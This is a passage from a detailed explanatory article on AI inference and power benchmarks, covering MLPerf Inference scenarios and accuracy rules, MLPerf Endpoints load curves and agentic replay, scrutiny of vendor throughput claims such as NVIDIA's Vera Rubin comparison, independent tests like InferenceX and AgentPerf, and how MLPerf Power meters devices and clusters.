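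MLPerf made an exception for the single-stream scenario, requiring only 1,024 queries so that phones could finish quickly. With that many queries, the formula gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points. The latency that a phone maker reports as the 90th percentile could therefore be anywhere from about the 88th to the 92nd percentile.

The formula also assumes that responses are independent, but one burst of requests can delay several queued responses in a row, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. MLPerf reduced the role of luck by requiring five server runs and reporting the lowest result. Multistream needed only one run, because 270,336 groups at 50-millisecond intervals take almost four hours.

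### Quality targets

Entrants can make a model faster by doing its arithmetic less precisely. The reference models store each weight as a 32-bit number, and many chips calculate much faster with 16, 8 or 4 bits. Lower precision also saves memory. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, which take about 102 megabytes at 32 bits and 26 at 8 bits.

MLPerf permits lower-precision arithmetic as long as the model keeps almost all of its accuracy. For most tasks, the target is 99% of the reference model's score in 32-bit arithmetic. The ResNet-50 reference model labels 76.46% of test images correctly, so an entry must reach about 75.70%. The designers chose 99% because 8-bit models easily reached it in their trials without retraining.

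The small models for phones were more sensitive to lower precision. When the designers converted MobileNet to 8-bit numbers, it lost too much accuracy to be useful, so they retrained it to tolerate the conversion, gave every entrant the new weights, and set its target at 98%.

A relative target lets an accurate model's errors grow by a larger proportion than a weak model's. ResNet-50's errors can increase from 23.5% to 24.3% of images, which few users would notice. But a model that is right 99% of the time could fall to 98%, doubling its errors. A hospital or a carmaker should probably check an entry's accuracy log as well as its speed.

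The accuracy target also sets a trade-off between accuracy and cost that companies usually choose for themselves. Reddi and colleagues give the example of losing 1% of accuracy to halve the cost, which is sensible for finding cat photographs but risky for detecting pedestrians. A cheap system that falls slightly short of the target can't appear in the closed division. The open division lets entrants set a different target, but its results generally can't be compared with one another.

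### What entrants may optimize

MLPerf publishes a complete list of forbidden techniques and only examples of permitted ones. The designers wanted to allow for unusual chips, whose makers might need methods that nobody had anticipated. Permitted changes include:

- using an approved number format, with a small fixed data set to adjust the model to it
- changing the batch size during the run
- fusing operations, so that the chip performs several steps without writing the intermediate results to memory
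- rearranging data in memory, or replacing a calculation with a mathematically equivalent one
- approximating a complicated function with a simpler one, such as a polynomial

The closed division forbids retraining the model or pruning it (removing weights that contribute little), mainly so that all entrants run the same weights and their results are comparable. Reddi and colleagues also worried that free choice would favor companies with large teams of machine-learning experts. But such companies do retrain and prune their models before deploying them, and Reddi and colleagues concede that the ban may be unrealistic in some cases. A chip built to run pruned networks quickly can show that advantage only in the open division.

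Entrants also may not tune a system to the test. LoadGen's random arrivals come from a fixed seed, so an engineer could work out in advance when every request would come, which is impossible with real users. The rules therefore prohibit using the seed, the known number of queries or the statistics of the data set. They prohibit caching answers too, although real services do it.

The data also make the benchmark less realistic. Industrial users told the designers that their images for object detection ranged from about 200 by 200 pixels to 8 megapixels. No good public collection of large, labeled images existed, so MLPerf enlarged smaller ones to 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. The enlarged images give the chip a realistic amount of work but contain no additional detail, so the accuracy score is weak evidence of how well the model would detect small objects in a sharp image.

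### The first measurements of the server gap

The designers compared the offline and server results of 11 arbitrarily chosen systems from the first round. On the five systems with translation results, throughput was 39 to 55% lower in the server scenario than offline. For ResNet-50 the loss ranged from 3 to 35%, averaging about 20%, and for MobileNet it averaged under 10%.

Reddi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the larger throughput loss on translation, including varying sentence lengths, a more complex network and less mature software. Their maximum loss of 35% for ResNet-50 may omit an outlier, because elsewhere in the paper they describe a system that lost about half its throughput or more on all three models.

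Differences this large can reverse a ranking. A system that processes 1,000 samples a second offline but loses 50% of that throughput as a server processes 500. Another that processes only 800 offline but loses 10% processes 720. The paper recommends reporting both scenarios, since a comparison without a latency limit has "little bearing" on one with a limit.

Buyers can't reliably calculate these results from a model's size either. On ten systems in the first round, one object-detection model needed 175 times as many operations per image as another, but its throughput was only 50 to 60 times lower.

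### How language models changed the limits

An image classifier gives its whole answer at once, so a single response time describes the user's wait. A language model produces its answer token by token, so longer answers take more time. A limit on total time would penalize long answers even if the system produced every token quickly.

MLPerf therefore sets two limits for its language models. The time to first token is the delay before the answer begins, and the time per output token is the average delay between later tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons (2026) gives the following limits, which apply at the 99th percentile:

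| Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token | Tokens per second for each user | Maximum time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2 s | 80 ms | 12.5 | 82 s |
| Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 67 | 16.5 s |

The newer interactive scenario has random arrivals, like the server scenario, but tighter latency limits, which differ between models. NVIDIA gives an interactive limit of 80 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 405B, the same as DeepSeek-R1's server limit. For GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons gives an interactive limit of 15 milliseconds per token, while NVIDIA gives 20, equivalent to about 67 and 50 tokens a second. Comparing interactive results across models therefore requires checking the limits first.

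The time to first token can be misleading for a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers. If the working takes 2,000 tokens at 80 milliseconds each, a user who sees only the final answer waits more than two and a half minutes, even though the first token arrived within two seconds.

The unit of throughput also changed from samples per second to tokens per second, which made answer length part of the test. For Llama 2 70B, an entry's answers must be at least 90% as long on average as the reference model's. Llama 3.1 405B also has an upper limit of 110%.

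The required number of queries has fallen sharply. The DeepSeek-R1 interactive test requires at least 4,388, presumably because each answer is long. The slowest 1% is then about 44 answers. By the 2019 formula, the margin is about 0.39 percentage points, almost eight times the original standard of 0.05.

GPT-OSS 120B was the first MLPerf Inference test to use different data for accuracy and speed. Entrants measure accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, with the model at high reasoning effort and limited to 32,768 tokens per answer. They measure speed on summaries of medical articles at low effort, where answers average about 1,250 tokens. MLCommons argues that deployed models handle both routine and difficult requests, and that separate data sets let it choose the best one for each purpose. To connect the two runs, it checks accuracy on one of the hard sets in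 performance mode and requires the average summary length to stay within 10% of the reference.

The speed figure applies only to the summaries. A company can't use this test to work out the cost of solving a difficult programming problem, because no entrant reports how fast its system solved one.

### Offline, server and interactive results in version 6.0

In version 6.0, NVIDIA reported DeepSeek-R1 throughput of 2,494,310 tokens per second in the offline scenario, 1,555,110 in the server scenario and 250,634 in the interactive scenario. The interactive limits appear to cut throughput by 90% relative to the offline scenario.

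Most of that apparent drop comes from the difference in system size. The offline and server results used 288 GB300 processors in four linked racks, and the interactive result used 72. Throughput per processor was 8,661 tokens a second for offline, 5,400 for server and 3,481 for interactive. The server figure is 38% below the offline figure, and the interactive figure is 60% below it.

NVIDIA's v6.0 results also include runs on 72 GB200 processors in every scenario, so these can be compared at the same system size. The table gives total tokens per second, with the change from the offline scenario in brackets.

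| Model, on 72 GB200 processors | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 486,141 | 336,106 (−31%) | 240,318 (−51%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 879,542 | 899,218 (+2%) | 624,929 (−29%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15,462 | 14,134 (−9%) | 14,010 (−9%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 888,054 | 810,104 (−9%) | 754,855 (−15%) |

The interactive latency limits roughly halved the throughput of DeepSeek-R1 but reduced that of Llama 3.1 405B, whose limits are far looser, by only 9%. GPT-OSS was slightly faster as a server than offline. A latency limit can't make a machine faster, so the offline run was probably less well tuned, or some processors were idle at the end while the longest answers finished.

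The 51% for DeepSeek-R1 understates the effect of the limits, because in the interactive scenario entrants could also use speculative decoding. In this technique, a small predictor guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own choices. This helps when tight limits force small batches, because the system then spends most of its time loading weights from memory and has spare computing power to check guesses.

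MLCommons requires every entrant to use DeepSeek's own predictor and guess three tokens ahead, and forbids retraining the predictor or reducing its precision. Otherwise an entrant could train a predictor on text like the benchmark's and get more correct guesses than it would with ordinary users.

Interactive limits can also change which hardware is best. B300 is sold in servers with eight processors, while GB200 racks link 72. These are the v6.0 figures for DeepSeek-R1, in tokens per second per processor:

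| System | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 processors | 8,791 | 7,552 | 617 |
| 72 GB200 processors | 6,752 | 4,668 | 3,338 |

A B300 processor was 30% faster than a GB200 offline, but the GB200 was more than five times as fast under the interactive limits. NVIDIA explains that in models like DeepSeek-R1, loading the weights of the specialized parts takes most of the time at high token rates. Spreading those parts over many linked processors gives each less to load. The B300 figures come from three different servers, so tuning may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

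Software can quickly shrink the gap between offline and server throughput. When DeepSeek-R1 entered the benchmark in version 5.1, in 2025, GB300 systems processed 5,842 tokens a second per processor offline and 2,907 in the server scenario, according to NVIDIA, which is 50% lower. Six months later, the best per-processor figures on the same hardware were 9,821 offline and 8,064 in the server scenario, which is 18% lower. The gap in one round is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in the next, especially for a new model.

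### What version 6.0 added

MLCommons published the v6.0 results on 1 April 2026. Apart from GPT-OSS 120B and the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1, the new tests were:

- Qwen3-VL 235B, which reads both images and text and classifies items from a Shopify product catalog
- Wan2.2, which generates video from a written description
- DLRMv3, a recommendation model that replaced the older DLRM-DCNv2
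- a new YOLO object-detection test, for which MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) credits engineers at Dell and AMD

The wider choice of tests made vendors harder to compare. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all claimed top positions, but used different models, scenarios and system sizes. Only NVIDIA's platform had results for DeepSeek-R1 interactive, so its lead on that test was uncontested.

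### What version 6.1 added

Version 6.1 followed on 16 September 2026, with a record 30 organizations. Its main addition was a test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents before a language model writes an answer. According to Digital Matters, this test times the whole chain, while other MLPerf Inference tests time a single model. One model converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system uses the vector to find candidate passages in a database, another model ranks them, and one or more language models write the answer. The result is much closer to what a user of a company's help page experiences, since a slow search delays the answer even when the language model is fast.

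The round also introduced a test of a coding agent on a small local machine. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (Daws, 2026) describes the workload as a set of multi-turn sequences. Delays add up over the turns, so if each turn is two seconds slower, the user waits an extra minute for a 30-turn task. MLPerf measures the agent's accuracy and speed separately, so neither figure alone gives the time per successfully completed task.

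MLCommons extended speculative decoding to a second interactive test. NVIDIA's results include a new interactive scenario for Qwen3-VL, which allows 1.5 seconds per query, compared with 12 seconds in the server scenario. NVIDIA no longer lists results for Llama 3.1 405B or DLRMv3. MLCommons may have retired those tests, or NVIDIA may have skipped them.

The largest DeepSeek-R1 totals again came from the largest systems. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD led both the offline and server scenarios with 512 of its MI355X processors. NVIDIA's best offline total was 2,705,130 tokens a second, on 288 GB300 processors. AMD's 512 processors could pass that total even if each was only 57% as fast as a GB300, so its lead is evidence that AMD can run a very large system, but not that its chip is faster.

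NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026) advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 for Vera Rubin, which entered this round as a preview system. That figure matches the Qwen3-VL result in the interactive scenario, where 72 Vera Rubin processors handled 1,307 queries a second and 72 GB300 processors handled 349. On the same model, Vera Rubin had 1.9 times the throughput of GB300 in the server scenario and 1.8 times in the offline scenario. A company that classifies its catalog overnight, which is an offline workload, should expect a speedup of about 1.8 times, less than half the advertised maximum.

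On DeepSeek-R1, Vera Rubin's server result was less than 1% below its offline result, so a limit of 80 milliseconds per token hardly constrains the new system. Its interactive result, however, was 45% below its offline result. As hardware improves, the original server limits will become less useful for comparing systems, and buyers will need results at higher speeds per user.

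## Served language models measured across load levels

The server scenario of MLPerf Inference fixes a latency limit and reports one throughput figure. A company that runs a language-model service can choose its own limit. It can serve a few users per machine quickly, or many users more slowly. Throughput depends on that choice, so a single figure describes only one way of running the service.

### One system at three loads

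To write each new token, the processors have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every conversation in progress. Suppose the reading takes 5 milliseconds and each conversation adds 0.02 milliseconds of its own work. In one step, every user receives one token:

step time = 5 ms + 0.02 ms × number of conversations

With five conversations, a step takes 5.1 milliseconds, so each user receives 196 tokens a second and the machine produces 980 in total. With 1,500 conversations, a step takes 35 milliseconds, so each user receives only 29 tokens a second, but the machine produces about 42,900. The total can't exceed 50,000 tokens a second, however many users join, because each token adds at least 0.02 milliseconds to the step.

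Real systems behave similarly. The table shows results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 from the MLPerf Endpoints results site. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes the results at the lightest and heaviest loads. NVIDIA (2026) quotes the middle result, for which the system served Kimi K3, a large open model. All three probably belong to the same curve, since the figures fit together well.

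| Simultaneous conversations | Tokens per second, whole system | Tokens per second, each user | Time to first token (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 s |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40.4 | 4.7 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 s |

Each row gives a system's load, throughput and latency at one measured setting, called an operating point. Interactivity is the tokens per second that each user receives, calculated here by dividing the total tokens per second by the number of conversations.

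Total output rises 61-fold from the lightest load to the heaviest, while each user's speed falls to a fifth and the first token takes 47 times as long. The last step, from 1,024 conversations to 1,536, probably isn't worthwhile for most services, because it increases users by 50% but output by only 18%, and it doubles the wait for the first token.

A Pareto curve contains only the operating points where no measure can improve without another getting worse. A setting that produced 35,000 tokens a second at 35 per user would not be on this system's curve of throughput against interactivity, because the 1,024-conversation point is better on both measures. If one system's curve lies above another's everywhere, that system is the better choice at any speed, but curves can cross. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X beats NVIDIA's GB300 on part of the curve, so a buyer can't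 rank the two without first deciding how fast the service has to be.

### How MLPerf Endpoints works

MLPerf Inference ran the load generator and the model server as a single local process. In Endpoints, according to MLCommons, a separate client sends requests over a standard interface such as HTTP, and the system under test is "simply a URL". The client can therefore test a rented cloud service the same way as an on-site machine. It spreads its work over several processes so it doesn't become the bottleneck when testing a whole rack.

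In Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), Kanter explains that customers now choose among purchased or rented hardware and managed services. The new design lets them compare response times across all three, but it doesn't show how many chips a managed service uses unless the operator discloses the number.

The Endpoints client also creates load differently from the server scenario of MLPerf Inference, in which requests arrive at random moments whether or not the system is keeping up. The client holds the number of simultaneous requests constant, sending a new one only when an earlier one finishes. With 100 requests in progress, it sends 10 a second if each takes 10 seconds, but only five a second if each takes 20. This keeps the queue from growing out of control, which would happen if real users kept arriving faster than the system could serve them.

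The submission tools that MLCommons published by June 2026 check these rules, among others:

- A curve needs at least 7 measured points and may have up to 32.
- The entrant declares the largest number of simultaneous requests the system supports, and the tools divide the range up to that number into four regions, from low latency to high throughput. Each region needs at least one point.
- Every point must run for a minimum time and complete a minimum number of queries.
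- All points must use the same data set, and the model's accuracy must reach a quality target.

Entrants must cover every region, so they can't publish only their best load. But seven points are few for a range that may extend from one request to thousands, and performance can change abruptly between them. Endpoints therefore draws a step function rather than a line joining the points. If a buyer of the Vera Rubin system above needs 35 tokens a second per user, a straight line between the two heavier loads would put throughput at about 46,200. The step function gives 41,414, the highest throughput measured at 35 tokens a second per user or better.

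Nutanix reports Kanter as saying that plotting results as a step function prevents performance from being misrepresented by 20 to 30%. MLCommons adds that a smooth line can hide memory overflows and sudden jumps in latency. However, a step function underrates a system whose measured points are widely spaced. The entrant can fix this by measuring more points, but has little reason to do so for an old product it is comparing with its new one.

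MLPerf usually publishes results every six months, but software alone can nearly triple a system's throughput in that time. Endpoints instead lets vendors submit results at any time and add points to a curve as their software improves. Some results on the site are provisional, meaning that MLCommons has not yet verified them and peer review may still change them. Two neighboring curves may also use software written months apart, so buyers should compare dates as well as speeds.

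### From the March demonstration to version 1.0

MLCommons and more than 35 partners developed the new framework in nine months, according to Nutanix. MLCommons released a demonstration, version 0.5, at NVIDIA's GTC conference on 19 March 2026. AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and NVIDIA submitted results on nearly a dozen systems, with models that included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

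Version 0.7 followed on 28 July. CoreWeave used 68 of the 72 processors in a GB200 rack to serve DeepSeek-R1 and produced 441,740 tokens a second with 16,384 simultaneous requests. That works out to about 27 tokens a second per user. CoreWeave praises the benchmark for reporting a whole curve, but its announcement leads with this result, which comes from the highest load tested. For 95% of requests, the first token arrived within 5.77 seconds, which would have exceeded the two-second limit in MLPerf Inference's server scenario. CoreWeave also advertises 6,496 tokens per second per processor, which a footnote correctly labels as calculated and unverified.

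Published delays use different percentiles. CoreWeave uses the 95th, the MLCommons results site charted the 99th for time to first token in June, and NVIDIA's figures for version 1.0 use the 90th. Comparing delays across versions therefore requires care. The 90th percentile is also a lenient standard for agents, since if an agent calls the model 30 times, on average about three of the calls will take longer than the reported delay.

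MLCommons almost certainly published the version 1.0 results on 9 November 2026. NVIDIA gives that date and states that it retrieved the results from the site the same day. Koparkar, writing on 16 November, mentions "results released today", which fits the training results that came out on the 16th. Nexithon Technologies gives 23 November, but NVIDIA was already quoting individual runs on the 16th, which rules out the later date. The 23rd may be when MLCommons added or updated a result.

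### Replaying an agent's work

Version 1.0 tests models on the work of agents, which call a model repeatedly while using tools such as a code editor or a customer database. Each call includes the conversation so far. In 230 of the benchmark's longer recorded sessions, NVIDIA found that the median length of this context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

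A server can avoid most repeated processing through prefix caching, which keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed. Suppose a session starts with 30,000 tokens and each of the next 29 calls adds 1,000. Over the 30 calls, the server processes about 1.3 million input tokens without a cache and 59,000 with one. But the saved results take up memory, and a busy server may have to discard them.

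Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on eight B300 GPUs. When the server kept saved results only in GPU memory, it repeated 60% of its prompt processing, and 44% of successful requests received a first token within five seconds. Adding shared storage for the saved results raised the share of successful requests meeting that limit to 97% and produced 3.7 times the output per GPU-hour. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but the effect is large and the explanation is sensible.

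The benchmark uses coding sessions and enterprise sessions, which Xu (2026) describes in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*. The coding sessions come from software-repair tasks and have long, growing contexts that fill the cache. Workato, a company that sells business automation, built the enterprise sessions from the structure of real business processes, with simulated customers and data. These sessions are usually shorter, but they start with a very long set of tool definitions and business rules that thousands of conversations share. In July 2026 the two sets together had more than 900 sessions and 30,000 calls.

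hvagadia (2026), a contributor to MLCommons' test software, sets out how the client replays a session:

1. The client sends the first recorded message and waits for the model's response.
2. It pauses for as long as the recording specifies, to imitate the time a tool takes to run.
3. It sends the next recorded message, along with the earlier conversation as recorded, and repeats this until the session ends.

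The load level is the maximum number of active conversations, each of which has at most one request in progress. Every request carries a session number so the server can send the request to the machine that holds the conversation's cache. The client can also add a short marker to each conversation's instructions, presumably to stop the server from reusing results saved from another copy of the same session.

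The history comes from the recording, so the model's new answers don't affect later inputs. If the model calls the wrong tool, the next message still contains the result of the right one. Every system therefore handles the same sequence of inputs, which makes the timing comparable. For the same reason, a replay can't measure whether an agent would have finished its task.

### Checking the answers

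Serving a model faster can worsen its answers, through low-precision arithmetic or software bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found 24 of 103 commercial endpoints statistically less accurate than the company's own copy of the same model.

According to NVIDIA, Endpoints checks the model's tool calls, and the intent it identifies in business workflows, against reference values during the timed runs. Xu adds that accuracy rules apply at three levels, so that a system can't win by cutting its answers short.

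The other check is a separate run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for whether the model's repair works. tianmu-li's *feat* (2026), a proposed addition to the test software, runs the model live on these problems with a simple agent program and scores it by the share it solves. The code prevents these problems from being used in the speed test, because sending them to a model without an agent program would not resemble real use.

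SWE-bench Verified, better known for ranking models, is used here to check whether a model still solves as many problems when served quickly. Every entrant serves the same model, so it matters little if the model saw some of the problems in training. Memorized answers could still hide some damage, because the model may recall them even after a loss of precision that would impair its reasoning on new problems.

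The check is also rather coarse. The proposed software runs 100 problems by default. If a model solves about 70% of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a drop from 70% to 65% could easily go unnoticed. Running all 500 would reduce the margin to about four points. Entrants may also tune their software separately for each load, but the June submission format has only one set of accuracy files for the whole curve, so the checks on tool calls have to catch any damage that occurs only at certain loads.

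In a presentation summarized by Tech Field Day, Kanter described judging the quality of generative and agentic systems as a complex challenge that remains on MLPerf's long-term agenda.

### The tenfold claim for Kimi K3

NVIDIA announced that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300 when serving Kimi K3, provided that both systems give each user at least 50 tokens a second on average. It compares these two operating points:

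| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | Provisional | Verified |
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous conversations | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414.2 | 2,210.4 |
| Average interactivity, as reported | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token (90% of requests) | 4.67 s | 2.31 s |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |

The arithmetic supports the claim:

Vera Rubin: 41,414.2 ÷ 100.89 = 410.5 tokens per second per kilowatt

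GB300: 2,210.4 ÷ 60 = 36.8 tokens per second per kilowatt

ratio: 410.5 ÷ 36.8 = 11.1

Vera Rubin handles 32 conversations per accelerator and GB300 handles one. This difference isn't unfair in itself, because the comparison fixes the speed each user must receive and measures how many users each system can support. But NVIDIA chose a speed at which GB300 can serve hardly anyone, and ratios become extreme near a system's maximum speed.

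The earlier formula shows why a newer machine's advantage in capacity depends on the speed required for each user. Suppose an old machine needs 17 milliseconds to read the weights and a new one needs 8.5, and each conversation adds 0.1 milliseconds on both. At 50 tokens a second per user, a step may take 20 milliseconds, which leaves room for 30 conversations on the old machine and 115 on the new one, a ratio of 3.8. At 25 tokens a second, a step may take 40 milliseconds, so the machines can handle 230 and 315 conversations, and the ratio falls to 1.4, even though the new machine reads weights twice as fast in both cases.

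Gaps between measured points can inflate the ratio further. GB300's point is at 56.2 tokens a second, so it might have served more users before its speed fell to 50. On the imaginary old machine, eight conversations would each receive 56.2 tokens a second. If that were its only measured point above 50, the new machine would appear under a step function to produce almost 13 times as much, instead of 3.8 times.

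The real effect may be much smaller. GB300 would need only 11% more throughput at 50 tokens a second to lower the ratio to ten, but 2.2 times as much to lower it to five. Readers can narrow the range by finding GB300's first point below 50 tokens a second on the results site.

Vera Rubin's users received tokens about 10% more slowly, and their 90th-percentile wait for the first token was twice as long, so Koparkar's description of the comparison as "at the same response speed" is too generous. A service that needed 90% of first tokens within three seconds would have to run Vera Rubin at a lighter load than this, with lower throughput.

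Whether a system reaches the threshold of 50 also depends on how one calculates interactivity. Dividing total output by the number of conversations gives 40.4 tokens a second for Vera Rubin and 46.1 for GB300, so neither system reaches 50. MLCommons' submission tools calculate one of their measures this way, while NVIDIA cites an "end-to-end average". The difference probably arises because a conversation counts as active even while it waits for a tool and receives no tokens.

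The power figures are provisioned power, the amount allotted to each system, not measured power. A lightly loaded system may draw much less than its allotment. If GB300 had drawn 40 of its 60 kilowatts while Vera Rubin drew its full allotment, the ratio would be 7.4.

Dividing by power is at least a more cautious comparison than dividing by chips. Vera Rubin has 3.15 kilowatts per accelerator and GB300 has 1.25, so the gain is larger per accelerator, at 28-fold. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the same pattern in NVIDIA's comparison of GB300 with the older H200, where GB300 supports about 41 times as many simultaneous agents per processor but 24 times as many per megawatt.

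The Vera Rubin result was also provisional, so it could still change. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone comparing results to identify differences in verification status and chip count. NVIDIA calls the result provisional and gives both chip counts in a footnote.

The size of the gain also depends on the test. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, based on NVIDIA's own tests on another agentic benchmark. The tenfold result is good evidence that Vera Rubin can run fast agentic services that strain GB300, but it is poor evidence about slower services, so a company can't assume its current electricity bill would fall to a tenth.

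### InferenceX, AgentX and AgentPerf

In MLPerf Endpoints, the companies that sell or rent out hardware run the tests and decide which systems to enter. SemiAnalysis, a research company that publishes a newsletter on the chip industry, runs its own tests through its InferenceX project. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that InferenceX continuously tests more than 1,000 chips, from NVIDIA's H200 to AMD's MI355X. A vendor therefore can't keep a weak product out of the comparison by not submitting it, and results can change as soon as the software does.

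SemiAnalysis released AgentX 1.0, the agentic part of InferenceX, in August 2026. It replays coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, compared with 262,000 in the Endpoints workload as of July. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the data and published it with the code, so anyone can repeat the test. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, 44% of the sessions include subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task. Subagents produce bursts of requests that a replay would miss if it sent only one request at a time per conversation.

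Like the timed part of Endpoints, AgentX measures the server rather than the agent. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* states that such a test doesn't grade whether the agent fixed the bug, but SemiAnalysis does check accuracy at every measured point.

InferenceX also estimates costs, which Endpoints does not yet do. Kanter said that total cost of ownership is hard to standardize, partly because electricity prices vary by location. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* gives a throughput of 3,976 tokens a second per processor and a cost of $0.12 per million tokens for Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second per user, which implies a price of about $1.72 per processor-hour. At the same hourly price, B200's peak throughput of 9,079 tokens a second would bring the cost down to about $0.05 per million tokens, so serving each user at 50 tokens a second costs more than twice as much per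 token as running at peak throughput.

That 3,976 isn't comparable with GB300's 46 tokens a second per accelerator on Endpoints, because SemiAnalysis prices total tokens, including the long inputs, while Endpoints counts only output. MLCommons' guidelines also forbid comparing MLPerf results with non-MLPerf results.

Artificial Analysis runs AgentPerf, another agentic test of hardware. Its *Inference Serving Configurations* lists 147 setups since June 2026, each with the model, number format, software and full launch command, so readers can see exactly what a result depends on. For example, one Vera Rubin entry uses eight processors and a development version of NVIDIA's serving software. Quilici and colleagues say InferenceX mainly follows public recipes, to measure the performance that customers actually get.

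All of these projects depend to some extent on the companies whose products they compare. An NVIDIA engineer and an Intel engineer chaired the group that created MLPerf's agentic test, and NVIDIA supplied the coding sessions. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA says it is driving the definition of Endpoints. AMD (2026) also advertises its role. But rival vendors have a strong incentive to catch one another's tricks during peer review.

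Koparkar calls AgentX and AgentPerf independent, and SemiAnalysis controls its own tests. But Quilici and colleagues thank many engineers at AMD and NVIDIA for contributing to AgentX. NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark* describes a version of the test in the company's own measurement software, and the 30-fold claim came from NVIDIA's testing, not SemiAnalysis's. A result is more independent when the benchmark's owner runs the test than when a vendor runs the same public code.

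Help from vendors also affects which systems score well. SemiAnalysis explains that NVIDIA's older Hopper chips do badly on Kimi K3 partly because nobody has written the specialized code they need. It attributes part of the gap between Hopper and the newer generation to the newer chips getting more engineering attention. A company that already owns Hopper chips might do better to pay for that engineering work than to replace the chips.

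## Metered power and energy, and how estimates compare

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Dividing power by throughput therefore gives the energy per unit of work:

joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a server draws 10,000 watts while it produces 20,000 tokens a second. It uses 0.5 joules per token, so a million tokens take 500,000 joules, or about 0.14 kilowatt-hours. A smaller server that draws 6,000 watts and produces 8,000 tokens a second uses 0.75 joules per token. It needs a smaller electrical supply but uses 50% more energy for the same work.

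Vendors often quote "tokens per watt", and Nexithon Technologies describes a scorecard by WEKA and Nebius that includes it as one of nine measures. The unit literally leaves out time, but it normally means tokens per second per watt, which is the same as tokens per joule.

### How MLPerf Power meters small devices and servers

MLPerf Power adds energy measurement to the existing MLPerf tests. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *MLPerf Power*, describe systems that draw from 5.64 milliwatts to 500 kilowatts. No single instrument covers that range, so the rules set out different procedures for small devices, servers and clusters. Each procedure is meant to measure the whole system while it runs the benchmark. If the benchmark takes less than 60 seconds, the system repeats it until 60 seconds have passed.

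The smallest devices, which do jobs such as listening for a wake word, draw so little power that current leaking in through a data cable can distort the result. To prevent this, the testers put a small circuit board and an electrical isolator between the device and the computer controlling the test. An energy monitor records the device's voltage and current, along with the signals the device sends on one of its pins when it starts and finishes. The controlling computer adds up the energy used between the two signals and divides it by the number of inferences.

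For a server, the meter measures the power coming from the wall:

1. A separate computer, the Director, synchronizes its clock with the server's.
2. The Director connects to a power analyzer of a type that SPEC has approved.
3. The server does a trial run to find its highest current and voltage. The analyzer then uses fixed ranges based on those peaks, which makes its readings more accurate.
4. The Director tells the server to start LoadGen, and logs the power with timestamps throughout the run.
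5. The testers match the power log to the timestamps in the performance log and average the readings from the execution phase.

A difference between the clocks matters most in short runs. If they are one second apart in a 60-second run, nearly 2% of the power readings come from outside the work being measured.

Wall meters are less suitable for very small computers. Tschand and colleagues found larger errors with power adapters under 75 watts. The meter also counts the power used by parts that the tester can't turn off, such as Wi-Fi, even though they contribute nothing to the result. There is no standard method for measuring phones yet, because connecting a phone to an external supply changes how it operates, and its speed changes as it heats up.

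### Measuring a training cluster

Metering thousands of machines separately would be impractical, so entrants measure a cluster's power with the sensors it already has. Each machine reports its own power through its management system. If that isn't possible, the entrant may take readings from the unit that distributes power to a group of machines, provided every machine on that unit is working on the job.

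Network switches are harder to measure because many don't report their power, and cloud companies may not want competitors to know how they connect their machines. The rules let entrants estimate the switches' power if they document the method.

A program then finds the start and stop times in the training log, calculates the energy each machine used between them, and adds up the energy of all the machines and switches. This total is called energy to train. Entrants have to document how accurate their sensors are, but they don't all use the same ones, so a difference of a few percent between two clusters could come from the sensors.

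### Cooling and idle time

An MLPerf Power result covers the accelerators, host processors, memory and any drives inside the machines. For clusters, it also includes the network. It leaves out separate storage machines and the data center's cooling and power distribution.

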